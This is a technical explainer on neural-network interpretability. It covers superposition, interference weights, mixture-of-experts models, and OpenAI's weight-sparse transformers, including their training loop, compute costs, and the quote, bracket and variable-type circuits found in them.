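Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, directly tested whether it helps to spread a fixed number of weights over more neurons. They trained a dense network, split each neuron into two or four, and divided the original neuron's inputs among the new ones without overlap. Each new neuron also needed outgoing weights, which raised the total, so they removed the smallest weights until the total was the same as before. Then they continued training.

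In one task, the network received 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four, and had to decide whether any group had all four inputs "yes". Each group counts as one feature.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 neurons, dense | 78.7% |
| 16 neurons, inputs divided at random | 88.7% |
| 16 neurons, each group's inputs kept together | 99.4% |

Random division helps because two features can fully collide in a neuron only if that neuron receives all eight of their inputs. When each neuron is split in two, each new neuron receives all eight with a probability of about (1/2)⁸. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of what it was. A single feature needs only four of those inputs in the same neuron, which remains much more likely.

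Kong and colleagues also found improvements on images, but they knew the true features only in the artificial tasks. On images, a division based on patterns in the network's weights did about as well as a random one. The gains were largest in narrow networks and shrank as the original network became wider, unless the number of image classes grew too. This pattern fits the idea that features share neurons because there are too few neurons.

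Extra neurons alone were not enough. Networks with as many neurons and weights, but with overlapping inputs, generally did worse.

Some of the evidence on superposition is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. One of Kong and colleagues' measures, the similarity between the weights of different neurons, fell after splitting. But two neurons with no inputs in common have a similarity of zero, so splitting would lower this measure even if it did not reduce superposition. The networks were also small, and splitting left each neuron with about a half or a quarter of its inputs, which is much less sparse than keeping one weight in a thousand.

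The experiment does not separate the effect of fewer connections per neuron from the effect of more neurons. Frankle and Bau's pruning experiments come closer to isolating the effect of fewer connections, because the number of units in the layer they studied stayed fixed. They found no increase in recognizable units, but they started from a network that had already learned its features, and they did not measure superposition. Gao and colleagues trained transformers to be weight-sparse from the start and still found some polysemantic nodes.

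### Interference weights

Superposition also makes connections misleading. In the two-feature example, multiplying *W*ᵀ by *W* gives the strength of the connection from each feature to each output:

```
                 feature 1   feature 2

   output 1          1          -1
   output 2         -1           1
```

The network needs the two connections with a strength of 1 to reproduce its inputs. The other two exist only because the features share a unit, and they cause all of the error when both features are active. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights, and in this example they are as large as the useful ones.

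The four numbers in this table are virtual weights. Each describes how one feature affects another, but the network has no separate parameters for them, only the two numbers in *W*.

Olah and colleagues trained a toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden units twice, from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights were mostly larger than the interference weights, but the two overlapped in size in a more complicated network, where features affected one another instead of only themselves.

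Researchers at Anthropic have since found interference weights in a trained language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using a larger set of features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

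They measure two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimate this as

½ E[Var_*p*(*a*)]

where *a* is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the score of each possible next token. The variance is taken over the model's output probabilities *p*, and E is the average over the text. Suppose one weight adds 4 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.00001. Its effectiveness in that context is about ½ × 4² × 0.00001, or 0.00008. Another weight adds only 1, but to a token with a probability of 0.5. Its effectiveness is ½ × 1² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, which is over a thousand times as much.

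A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when the researchers remove it. The value is negative if the weight was doing harm. Helpfulness is the more direct test of whether a weight is useful, but measuring it for most kinds of weight takes a lot of computation, even in this small model.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the token "IN" comes just before the final "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is slightly harmful, but it has little effect because other parts of the model counteract it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place.

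Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, although for one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and made sense. Effectiveness was a better guide than magnitude because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights could be either helpful or harmful.

Interpreting a dense model by keeping only its largest virtual weights is risky, because some of those weights will be interference and some of the discarded ones will be useful. In the model Turner and colleagues tested, removing the smallest weights did much more harm than removing the same number of the least effective ones. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01.

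Even with better selection, the resulting model was not one a person could read. In a sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, more than the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that the solution is to choose better features rather than to find a better way of ranking weights.

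None of this shows that Gao and colleagues are wrong to keep the largest weights when they train sparse transformers, because they select among the model's actual parameters and the remaining weights can adapt as training continues. Sparse parameters also produce fewer nonzero virtual weights. Suppose one neuron writes to 4 of 2,048 channels and a later neuron reads from 4, all chosen at random. The chance that they share a channel is about 0.8%, so the direct virtual weight between them is almost always exactly zero, whereas in a dense model it almost never is. But if a channel carries two features, a neuron that reads from it to get one will also receive the other.

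### Superposition in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models offer a related test, although their weights are dense. A router chooses which sub-networks, called experts, process each input, and features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adds experts to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. It compares a dense network of 20 hidden units with models that divide 20 units among 4, 10 or 20 experts, all of which had to reproduce 100 features. The more experts a model had, the fewer features it stored per hidden unit. The dense network stored more features than it had units, while the models with experts tended to store about as many features as units.

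Chaudhari and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that sparse routing may make models easier to interpret without sacrificing performance. The dense network had a lower loss than every mixture-of-experts model, however rare the features were, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Some of the reduction in superposition came from storing fewer features, as in the first row of the table of weight limits.

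Their measure may also exaggerate the trend. As they describe it, the formula averages over experts, weighted by routing shares that already add up to one, and then divides by the number of experts used per input. That number rose from one to five as the total number of experts increased, so the score could fall even if each expert stored as many features as before.

Not every expert specialized. In a larger experiment with 1,000 experts across 100 models, 461 experts had no feature free of superposition when the router started from ordinary random weights. That number fell to 335 when the router started with particular features assigned to each expert.

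Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. They tested how well a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or types of code, from a small number of neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model may have a neuron dedicated to that concept. Single neurons often did nearly as well as larger groups in mixture-of-experts models, but did much worse in dense models. The difference was greater in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored lower than a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%.

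A larger total number of parameters doesn't easily explain this. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for each token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion.

However, the test favors mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer in a dense model but the best expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model, which gives the latter many more chances of a high score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. The router may already have excluded most of the inputs in which other concepts would activate a neuron, so the neuron can look dedicated to one concept. That may still be useful to someone studying the model, since the neuron doesn't receive those inputs in practice either. But the improvement is then partly due to the router, and a weight-sparse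 model without one may not show the same improvement.

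## Training a transformer with most weights at zero

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues have no router, so if their neurons are easier to interpret than those of a dense model, the limit on weights must be the main reason. OpenAI published the work in November 2025, and Gao and colleagues presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The models closely resemble GPT-2, usually have eight layers, and predict the next token of Python code. At the usual width of 2,048 channels, a model has roughly 400 million weights, nearly all of which end up at zero.

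The code is simpler than what programmers write, and two versions of GPT-4 generated all of it. It consists of 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive Python and 25 billion tokens meant to be closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple part would make clear circuits appear in smaller models, but they did not test this.

### The training loop

```
start with a dense model
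for each training step:
    compute the loss on a batch of code
    compute the gradient for every weight, including the zeros
    let AdamW update every weight
    f = the fraction of weights allowed to be nonzero at this step
    for each weight matrix:
        keep the fraction f of entries with the largest absolute values
        set the other entries to zero
        (but leave each neuron and attention channel at least 4 nonzero values)
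```

A weight's gradient measures how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly. AdamW, a standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of the update. Gao and colleagues keep the gradients and both averages dense, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again.

A zeroed weight starts every step from zero, so it comes back only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. Suppose that cutoff is 0.01. After an update of 0.004, the weight is set back to zero at the end of the step. But the optimizer keeps its running averages, so if the following gradients point the same way, the updates grow. An update of 0.012 would bring the weight back, and another weight would be set to zero in its place.

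The fraction of weights allowed to be nonzero falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% in the largest and sparsest models. Because the decline is linear, most of the proportional reduction comes late. If the target is one weight in a thousand at the halfway point, half of the weights are still nonzero after 25% of training and a tenth after 45%, and the fraction then falls a hundredfold in the next 5%.

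Sparser models also need larger updates. Gao and colleagues multiply the usual learning rate by 1/√L0, so cutting L0 to a thousandth raises the rate about 32-fold. Without this change, gradually tightening the limit on L0 had no benefit.

Much of the recipe comes from trial and error. A bug made the embeddings (the numbers representing each token) and the biases go from dense to sparse quite suddenly midway through training. Fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so the researchers left it in. They also tried replacing the hard cutoff with the smooth approximation of an L0 penalty from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. Under a strong penalty, this method often set every weight to zero. Even after they added a floor to prevent this, the loss was slightly higher than with the hard cutoff at every level of sparsity.

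One part of the model stays dense on purpose. It is a table with one row and one column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, and it adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current token alone. This saves the sparse weights from having to memorize which tokens commonly follow which. The table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the 0.9 million nonzero weights in the models with the smallest budget, but each entry has an obvious meaning. (The models also have mild activation sparsity, with about one activation in four nonzero.)

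### Two controls

Gao and colleagues can set a model's total number of weights and its number of nonzero weights (L0) separately. In their main comparison, the total ranges from roughly ten million to a billion, and L0 ranges from 0.9 million to 14.8 million. They compare each model's loss on code with the size of its circuits for a set of simple tasks.

Lowering L0, the number of nonzero weights, while keeping the total number of weights fixed makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model without changing L0 improves both the loss and the circuits. This is surprising because the wider model has no more nonzero weights to compute with.

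What it has is more choice about where to put them. A 2 by 2 matrix with two nonzero weights can have them in 6 different arrangements, while a 3 by 3 matrix with two nonzero weights has 36. Gao and colleagues note that specifying which weights are nonzero takes roughly L0 log *N* bits, where *N* is the total number of weights. This table gives the exact count for a single square matrix with 16,384 nonzero weights:

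| Width | Total weights | Fraction nonzero | Average per neuron | Bits to specify the positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 million | 1 in 64 | 16 | 122,000 |
| 2,048 | 4.2 million | 1 in 256 | 8 | 155,000 |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 1 in 1,024 | 4 | 187,000 |

Each doubling of the width adds two bits per nonzero weight. A wide network can also reproduce any narrower one by leaving its extra neurons unused, so widening never reduces what the network could compute in principle. As the average number of connections per neuron falls, a person has fewer to trace for each neuron. Similarly, in the toy model with two features and two nonzero weights, adding a second hidden unit removed both the error and the sharing.

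More possible arrangements help only if training finds a good one, and Gao and colleagues believe that their method does not search as efficiently as it could. Widening a model also takes more compute, even at the same L0. Doubling the width quadruples the total number of weights, and because ordinary hardware multiplies by the zeros as well, the compute per token roughly quadruples too.

Two other results complicate the trade-off. Training on more tokens lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger, so even at a fixed size and sparsity, a better model can be harder to interpret. A different measure of interpretability also ranks the models differently. Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with one of two values, reasoning that a feature that is either on or off needs less explaining than one whose exact strength matters. Wider models did better on this test, as they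 did on circuit size, but at a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights did better. The results were noisy, and some features that failed the test still made sense (one had three levels, for being outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list). Still, they suggest that a model with very few connections may encode more information in the strength of each activation.

### Where the compute goes

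Gao and colleagues estimate that their models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, partly because multiplying by zeros still takes compute. Suppose a sparse model with 400 million weights is as capable as a dense one with 2 million. If the hardware processes every weight, including the zeros, the sparse model needs 200 times as much compute per token.

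Graphics processors (GPUs) are bad at skipping zeros because most of their speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The processor fetches these blocks from memory as contiguous tiles, and a single operation can cover a tile as large as 128 by 256. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered, a tile of that size contains about 33 of them on average, so there are practically no empty tiles to skip.

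The processor's ordinary cores can handle scattered numbers, but they are much slower. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the ordinary cores about 60 trillion. A program on the ordinary cores therefore has to skip about 94% of the work to match the speed of the dense version on the tensor cores. With one weight in a thousand nonzero, it could at best be about 60 times faster than the dense version, before counting the time it takes to fetch scattered numbers from memory. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the ordinary cores were faster only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

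That would help a finished model more than one in training. For each weight matrix, a training step does three multiplications of about equal size:

- weights times activations, to compute the output
- weights times errors, to pass the errors back to earlier layers
- errors times activations, to compute the gradient of every weight

The first two multiplications involve the sparse matrix, so a program could skip the zeros. The third multiplies two matrices that aren't weight-sparse. Only a few of the resulting gradients matter, but finding out which ones requires comparing all the updated weights. Even if the first two multiplications took no compute, the third would limit the reduction to a factor of three. Letting weights return therefore accounts for a large part of the compute that training requires.

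Gao and colleagues suggest searching only occasionally, or approximately, for weights that become nonzero again. The gradual schedule would then be the next obstacle, because about half the weights are nonzero on average during the first half of training, which makes about a quarter over the whole run. Even a program whose compute was exactly proportional to L0 would still do a quarter of the dense work. This may be the easiest problem to solve, since they also tried schedules that reach the target sparsity within the first few steps and got a similar final loss.

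Memory is another problem, because AdamW's two running averages take up as much space as in a dense model. Keeping only their most important values made training noticeably worse. Finding the largest entries of every matrix at every step is also slow. The standard method sorts the numbers, but Gao and colleagues found it much faster to guess a cutoff, count the entries above it, and adjust the guess.

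Some compute is wasted on dead neurons, which no longer contribute. The minimum of four nonzero values per neuron, meant to keep neurons from dying, makes the loss worse and has an unclear effect on interpretability. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use it again. It may keep useless neurons alive, which would make a random sample of neurons look less interpretable than it should.

The factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore comes partly from the hardware and partly from this particular code, which the researchers chose to keep easy to change instead of rebuilding it around faster methods. An independent reimplementation, described in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trains about three times faster in its developer's tests.

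### Faster programs for sparse matrices

Several groups worked on the hardware problem in 2026, though mostly to make models more efficient rather than more interpretable. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu, 2026) comes closest to what Gao and colleagues need. It presents SNACK, a replacement for an ordinary layer, designed for weights that are zero at arbitrary positions. SNACK stores only the nonzero weights, each with its row and column. With 95% of the weights at zero and one input at a time, it multiplied a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix seven times faster than the usual method, which simulates sparsity by applying a mask to a dense matrix.

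But applying the mask takes time. Gao and colleagues set the weights to zero once per step and then multiply as usual, so a plain dense matrix is a better comparison for their purposes. Multiplying by a sparse matrix with a twentieth of the weights was 3.5 times as fast as multiplying by the dense one. The advantage also depends on processing very few inputs at once. With as few as four inputs on a data-center GPU, another sparse program was faster for the larger matrices.

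The memory savings may matter more. Training GPT-2 with 99% of its weights at zero used up to 40% less peak memory than training with masks. SNACK also avoids the compute-intensive third multiplication by computing gradients only for weights that are already nonzero. A weight at zero then has no gradient, so it can't become nonzero again as Gao and colleagues' loop requires, and a separate rule has to decide which connections to add. It isn't yet known whether a model trained this way would have equally small circuits.

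Zeros at arbitrary positions are harder to use for speed when fewer weights are zero. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that when about half of the weights are zero, no existing GPU program for multiplying sparse matrices is faster than the dense equivalent. They propose a new program that uses the tensor cores, but only for running a model after training.

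The alternative is to arrange the zeros in a pattern that suits the hardware. Nvidia's GPUs support 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four neighboring weights are nonzero. A matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand fits this pattern almost automatically, but the hardware still processes half of the positions, so the speedup can't exceed twofold. Gao and colleagues tried 2:4 sparsity and generally got a smaller speedup. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, found that storing numbers at lower precision was both faster and more accurate than adding 2:4 sparsity, as long as the GPU supported a lower precision. Two widely used open-source tools for running compressed models, vLLM and LLM Compressor, dropped support for the pattern in 2026 because few people used it.

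Larger blocks give larger speedups. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) reports that, at a target of 5% nonzero weights, layers with 16 by 16 blocks ran 1.49 times as fast as dense layers, and layers with 64 by 64 blocks ran 2.33 times as fast. But blocks lose some of the interpretability that sparsity can provide. A neuron in a 64 by 64 block has 64 connections, and the other 63 neurons in the block connect to the same 64 units, so a person could no longer trace each neuron's few inputs separately.

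The program in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* exploits zeros in activations, not weights. It made a model with 2 billion parameters 20.5% faster to run and 21.9% faster to train, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the weight matrices stay dense, so each neuron has as many connections as before, and the program doesn't reduce the extra compute that weight sparsity requires.

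None of this work comes close to closing the 100- to 1,000-fold gap. Gao and colleagues doubt that anything will close it completely, even on purpose-built hardware. A chip that handles scattered weights has to route each one individually, and the wiring for this takes up space that a chip for dense weights can use for arithmetic. The researchers are more hopeful about combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, which would let a model have more nonzero weights without using all of them on every input.

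### How far the method scales

Besides the limit imposed by compute, Gao and colleagues report difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They repeat this in the same words in their 2026 ICML abstract, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed both this limit and the compute needed for training as unsolved problems.

Other researchers have used the same method to train models that have more nonzero weights but are much less sparse. The models in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) predict steps in computer-checked proofs. They have about 416 million weights, of which 25% to 90% are zero, depending on the model. The sparsest has about 42 million nonzero weights.

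Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train frontier models (the most capable ones at any time) this way. In a forum post about the paper, they say they mainly hope to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It would serve as a model organism, as fruit flies do in biology, simple enough to study completely but sharing important mechanisms with the models researchers most want to understand. If the same small circuits recur in models of every size, researchers with a catalog of them would know what to look for in a frontier model.

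Sparse models are still far from matching GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Tens of millions of nonzero weights is less than a thousandth of that, although a sparse model might need far fewer nonzero weights than GPT-3. At the current ratio, training a sparse model to match GPT-3 would also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a comparable dense one.

The plan also depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways, and the evidence for that is preliminary. Gao and colleagues compared the loss of sparse and dense models on individual tokens and found that it was high on mostly the same ones. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts. But some tokens are hard for any model to predict because the text before them doesn't determine what comes next, so two models could have high loss on the same tokens while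 using quite different circuits.

Even a sparse GPT-3 might be too complicated to understand. Gao and colleagues expect that explaining complex behavior in terms of single neurons and channels would require enormous circuits, which people might need other AI systems to interpret. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparser weights would not provide one.

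## The circuits found in weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues base most of their case for weight sparsity on the circuits behind simple behaviors. They wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two next tokens in Python code. In one task, the model closes a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to tell from a file's name whether the program is about to read the file or write to it. The examples come in pairs with opposite answers, and in the quote task the paired examples differ only in the opening quote.

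### From a task to a circuit

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers remove as many nodes as they can while the model still performs the task. A node is a single neuron, a query, key or value channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The researchers remove a node by freezing its activation at its average over the training data. They remove the same nodes for every example and at every token, so the circuit has to account for the whole task and not just for one prediction.

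There are far too many combinations of nodes to try them all, so Gao and colleagues learn which ones to keep. They give each node a number τ between −1 and 1. The node is on if τ is positive and off otherwise. With the model's weights fixed, they adjust these numbers to minimize

task loss + *c* × (number of nodes that are on)

where *c* is the price of keeping a node.

A switch like this gives training no useful gradient, because moving τ from −0.2 to −0.1 changes nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore use a surrogate gradient. The model runs with the real on-off switches, but the gradient calculation treats each switch as a smooth S-shaped curve. Suppose a node is off, with τ at −0.1, and the surrogate gradient indicates that turning it on would lower the task loss by 0.02. If the penalty *c* is 0.0001, the reduction in loss is much larger than the penalty, so τ rises over several steps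 until it passes zero and the node turns on. If the reduction were only 0.00005, τ would fall instead.

Finally, they search for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. A loss of 0.15 means giving the right token a probability of about 86%, whereas guessing between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69. They also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores because pruned models are often badly calibrated, but they say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general. The results depend heavily on settings such as *c*, so they run the search 256 times for each combination of model and task.

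Freezing nodes at their average is stricter than activation patching, a common alternative that replaces a node's activation with its value on the other example in the pair. Patching doesn't reveal which nodes carry information that the two examples share. For instance, one task depends on whether a variable holds a string or a set (a Python collection of items). Both examples in a pair use the same variable name, so a patched node would still carry the right name, and the nodes that copy the name would seem unnecessary. In early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfactory circuits.

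### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by its number of edges. They report the geometric mean of this number across tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. For example, if three circuits have 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 370.

The main comparison was between a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss (the loss on ordinary code). After pruning, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. The two models predict code equally well, so the difference can't be due to the sparse model being less capable.

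But a fourfold reduction in neurons and channels would be enough to explain the 16-fold reduction in edges, because nearly every possible edge between nodes exists in a dense model. If 40 channels feed 40 neurons, that makes 1,600 edges, and with 10 of each it makes 100. A sparse model can also have fewer edges with the same number of nodes, as Zhang's pruned vision transformers did.

Counting edges is still reasonable, since a person has to trace them. But the count doesn't measure whether the nodes they connect make sense, so Gao and colleagues also interpreted three circuits by hand.

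### Sufficient and necessary

The search tests whether a circuit is sufficient, because it freezes everything outside the circuit and still requires the model to reach the target loss. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze its nodes and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks became much worse, and freezing larger circuits hurt it slightly more.

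A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second if the model has another way to get the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives examples from another sparse language model, tested on 16 prompts, most in the style of simple stories. In 14 cases, a circuit of 20 neurons gave the expected next word at least 95% of its usual probability. But removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some words, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it left most of the probability intact, which suggests that redundant pathways supported the same word.

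Passing both tests is good evidence that a circuit matters, but it doesn't establish that the circuit works the same way inside the full model. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not fully meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under that standard, setting an irrelevant node to any value it takes on the training data, not just its average, should not affect performance on the task. This was much harder to satisfy in early tests. An independent replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, argues that the circuits misrepresent what the model computes.

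### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues say they are confident in their account of the quote circuit. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the circuit comes from an older model with 118 million weights, trained by a slightly different method. The other two circuits come from a model with 475 million weights.

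In this model's vocabulary, an opening parenthesis and the quote after it form a single token, either `("` or `('`. The closing tokens are `")` and `')`. As OpenAI describes it, the circuit has four steps:

1. The token's starting numbers mark a single quote in one residual channel and a double quote in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels and write to two new ones. Channel 985, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. Channel 460, the quote-type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
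3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. It finds the opening quote and copies the type into channel 83 at the last token.
4. Channel 83 raises the score of the matching closing token.

The third step works because the key is high only at the opening quote. Suppose the product of query and key is 8 there and 0 at the nine other tokens. The softmax then gives the opening quote *e*⁸ / (*e*⁸ + 9), or 99.7%, of the attention, so the head copies almost nothing from the words inside the string.

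Here is the circuit on two strings that differ only in their quotes:

| | `print("circuits` | `print('circuits` |
|---|---|---|
| Opening token | `("` | `('` |
| Quote detector at that token (channel 985) | positive | positive |
| Quote type at that token (channel 460) | positive | negative |
| Where the head attends from the last token | the opening token | the opening token |
| Copied quote type at the last token (channel 83) | positive | negative |
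| Prediction | `")` | `')` |

This also accounts for all 12 nodes. The MLP layer reads two channels, uses two neurons and writes two channels. The attention layer reads those two channels, uses a query, a key and a value, and writes one channel. Six of the nine edges are in the MLP layer. The other three run from the quote detector to the key, from the quote type to the value, and from the value to channel 83.

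The query needs no edge because it is nearly constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing it at one value across all their training data, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero instead raised the loss by 0.000147.

They also checked what some of the nodes do in code unrelated to the task. Channel 83's output from this head was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it was such a clear case, and say that not all nodes are like it.

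The 12 nodes alone can't distinguish the latest opening quote from an earlier one, because the key depends only on the token. If a program contained an earlier string with the other kind of quote, the head would divide its attention between the two. The full model would need something more to handle that case, and Gao and colleagues claim their mechanism only for the strings in their task.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a similar circuit in a model of about GPT-2's size. The first MLP layer builds features for the quotes, and one later head copies the quote type. That circuit's nodes are whole layers and heads, so the resemblance is rough, and the paper does not claim that the two mechanisms are identical.

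### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to end a list with `]` if it is flat, as in `[5, 3]`, or with `]]` if it is a list inside a list, as in `[[5, 3]]`. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the model does this by measuring how deeply the brackets are nested.

The embedding of the token `[` puts a signal in three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 combines them into one value channel, which is active at every opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero, so its query-key products are about the same for every token, and the softmax spreads attention about equally. The head therefore averages the bracket signal over all tokens so far and writes the result to channel 1249, which serves as the measure of nesting depth.

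The average can take many values, but the model has to predict one of two endings. A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer using an attention sink, a learned number that competes with the tokens for attention. The head uses the depth as its query. In a flat list, the query-key products are far below the sink, which takes nearly all the attention, so the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, the products are far above the sink, and the head writes a strong signal to channel 1079, which favors `]]`.

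The softmax makes this switch sharp. If only one token competed with the sink, it would get 0.2% of the attention when its product was 6 below the sink's, and 99.8% when its product was 6 above.

### Two predicted failures

An average is a poor way to count brackets, and Gao and colleagues used this to predict where the model would go wrong. Suppose the bracket signal is 1 at each `[` and 0 at every other token, and the threshold is 0.07. (These numbers are made up, but the arithmetic is the circuit's.)

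| Context | `[` tokens | All tokens | Average | Ending | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` | yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | yes |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 26 | 0.08 | `]]` | no |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | no |

For the first failure, they put a comment above a flat list:

```
# Don't get distracted: [
values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12
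```

Python ignores comments, so the bracket in the first line should make no difference. But it raises the average, and the model ended the list with `]]`.

The second failure came from making nested lists longer. As the lists grew, up to about 70 elements, the two brackets became a smaller share of the context. The activation of channel 1249 fell, and so did the probability of the correct ending, until the model gave `]` a higher probability. This happened in the full model as well as the pruned circuit.

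These predictions are the best evidence in the paper that the researchers understood what the model was doing. The search only returns circuits that work on the task's own examples. But it never used misleading comments or very long lists, and a wrong account of the mechanism would have been unlikely to predict both failures. An ordinary test of accuracy on the task would have missed them.

Dense models of similar capability also failed on the long lists, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the failure isn't peculiar to sparse models. It is also a small example of how they hope sparse models will be useful, since studying a sparse model revealed a weakness in dense ones. The dense models may fail because they also average over the context, or they may find long lists difficult for other reasons. Finding out would require identifying the mechanism in a dense model.

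### Tracking the type of a variable

The third circuit handles a variable called `current`, which a program sets to either `set()` or `""`, an empty string. Many lines later, the model has to predict what follows `current`. The right answer is `+=` for a string and `.add` for a set, because Python uses `.add` to add an item to a set.

The model can't simply look up the earlier mention of `current`, because the type comes in a later token, `set()` or `""`. It solves this with two attention heads:

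1. When the program creates the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` into the position of the `set()` or `""` token.
2. When the name comes up again, a head in layer 6 looks for positions that carry the same name. It finds the `set()` or `""` token and copies the type to the current position.

If the program began with `current = set()`, the second head therefore retrieves "set", and the model predicts `.add`. The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels. Gao and colleagues present this as a partial explanation because not every node can be interpreted on its own. They describe what the two heads do, but not what every channel contributes.

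### What the diagrams leave out

Each of these circuits took about one researcher-day to interpret, and Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple. Part of the work was removing nodes by hand, because the search often leaves in nodes that barely affect task performance.

In the full model's bracket circuit, an attention layer after the first one also writes to the depth channel, and the last MLP layer also processes the signal for `]]`. The researchers left both out of their simplified description and scaled up the remaining signals to compensate. They warn that such scaling can hide superposition, so they checked whether the removed parts were redundant. Removing the later attention layer's contribution to the depth channel raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004, while replacing it with a scaled copy of the earlier layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. So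 the later layer mostly amplifies the earlier one, but just under a fifth of its effect remains unexplained. For the last MLP layer, the unexplained part is just over a fifth.

The components in each circuit also have many edges that lead elsewhere in the model:

| Circuit | Components | Edges connecting them to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing quotes | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
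| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Type of a variable | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 |

The bracket row doesn't include the parts removed by hand. Those consist of 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges.

These outside edges matter because Gao and colleagues would eventually like to find circuits by reading a model's connections, without choosing a task first. A task-based search can only find circuits for behaviors that someone has already thought of. Because the quote circuit involves only 41 edges, they are optimistic that a person could have found it by reading the connections. They think this would probably be difficult for the bracket circuit and might be difficult for the variable circuit.

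Some of the outside edges presumably serve other functions. Gao and colleagues report that a concept in their circuits is often spread over several nodes that also do other work, especially for harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may always be worthwhile for a model, in which case even sparser or larger models will have some. Alternatively, their models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while sparse autoencoders can have millions of features.

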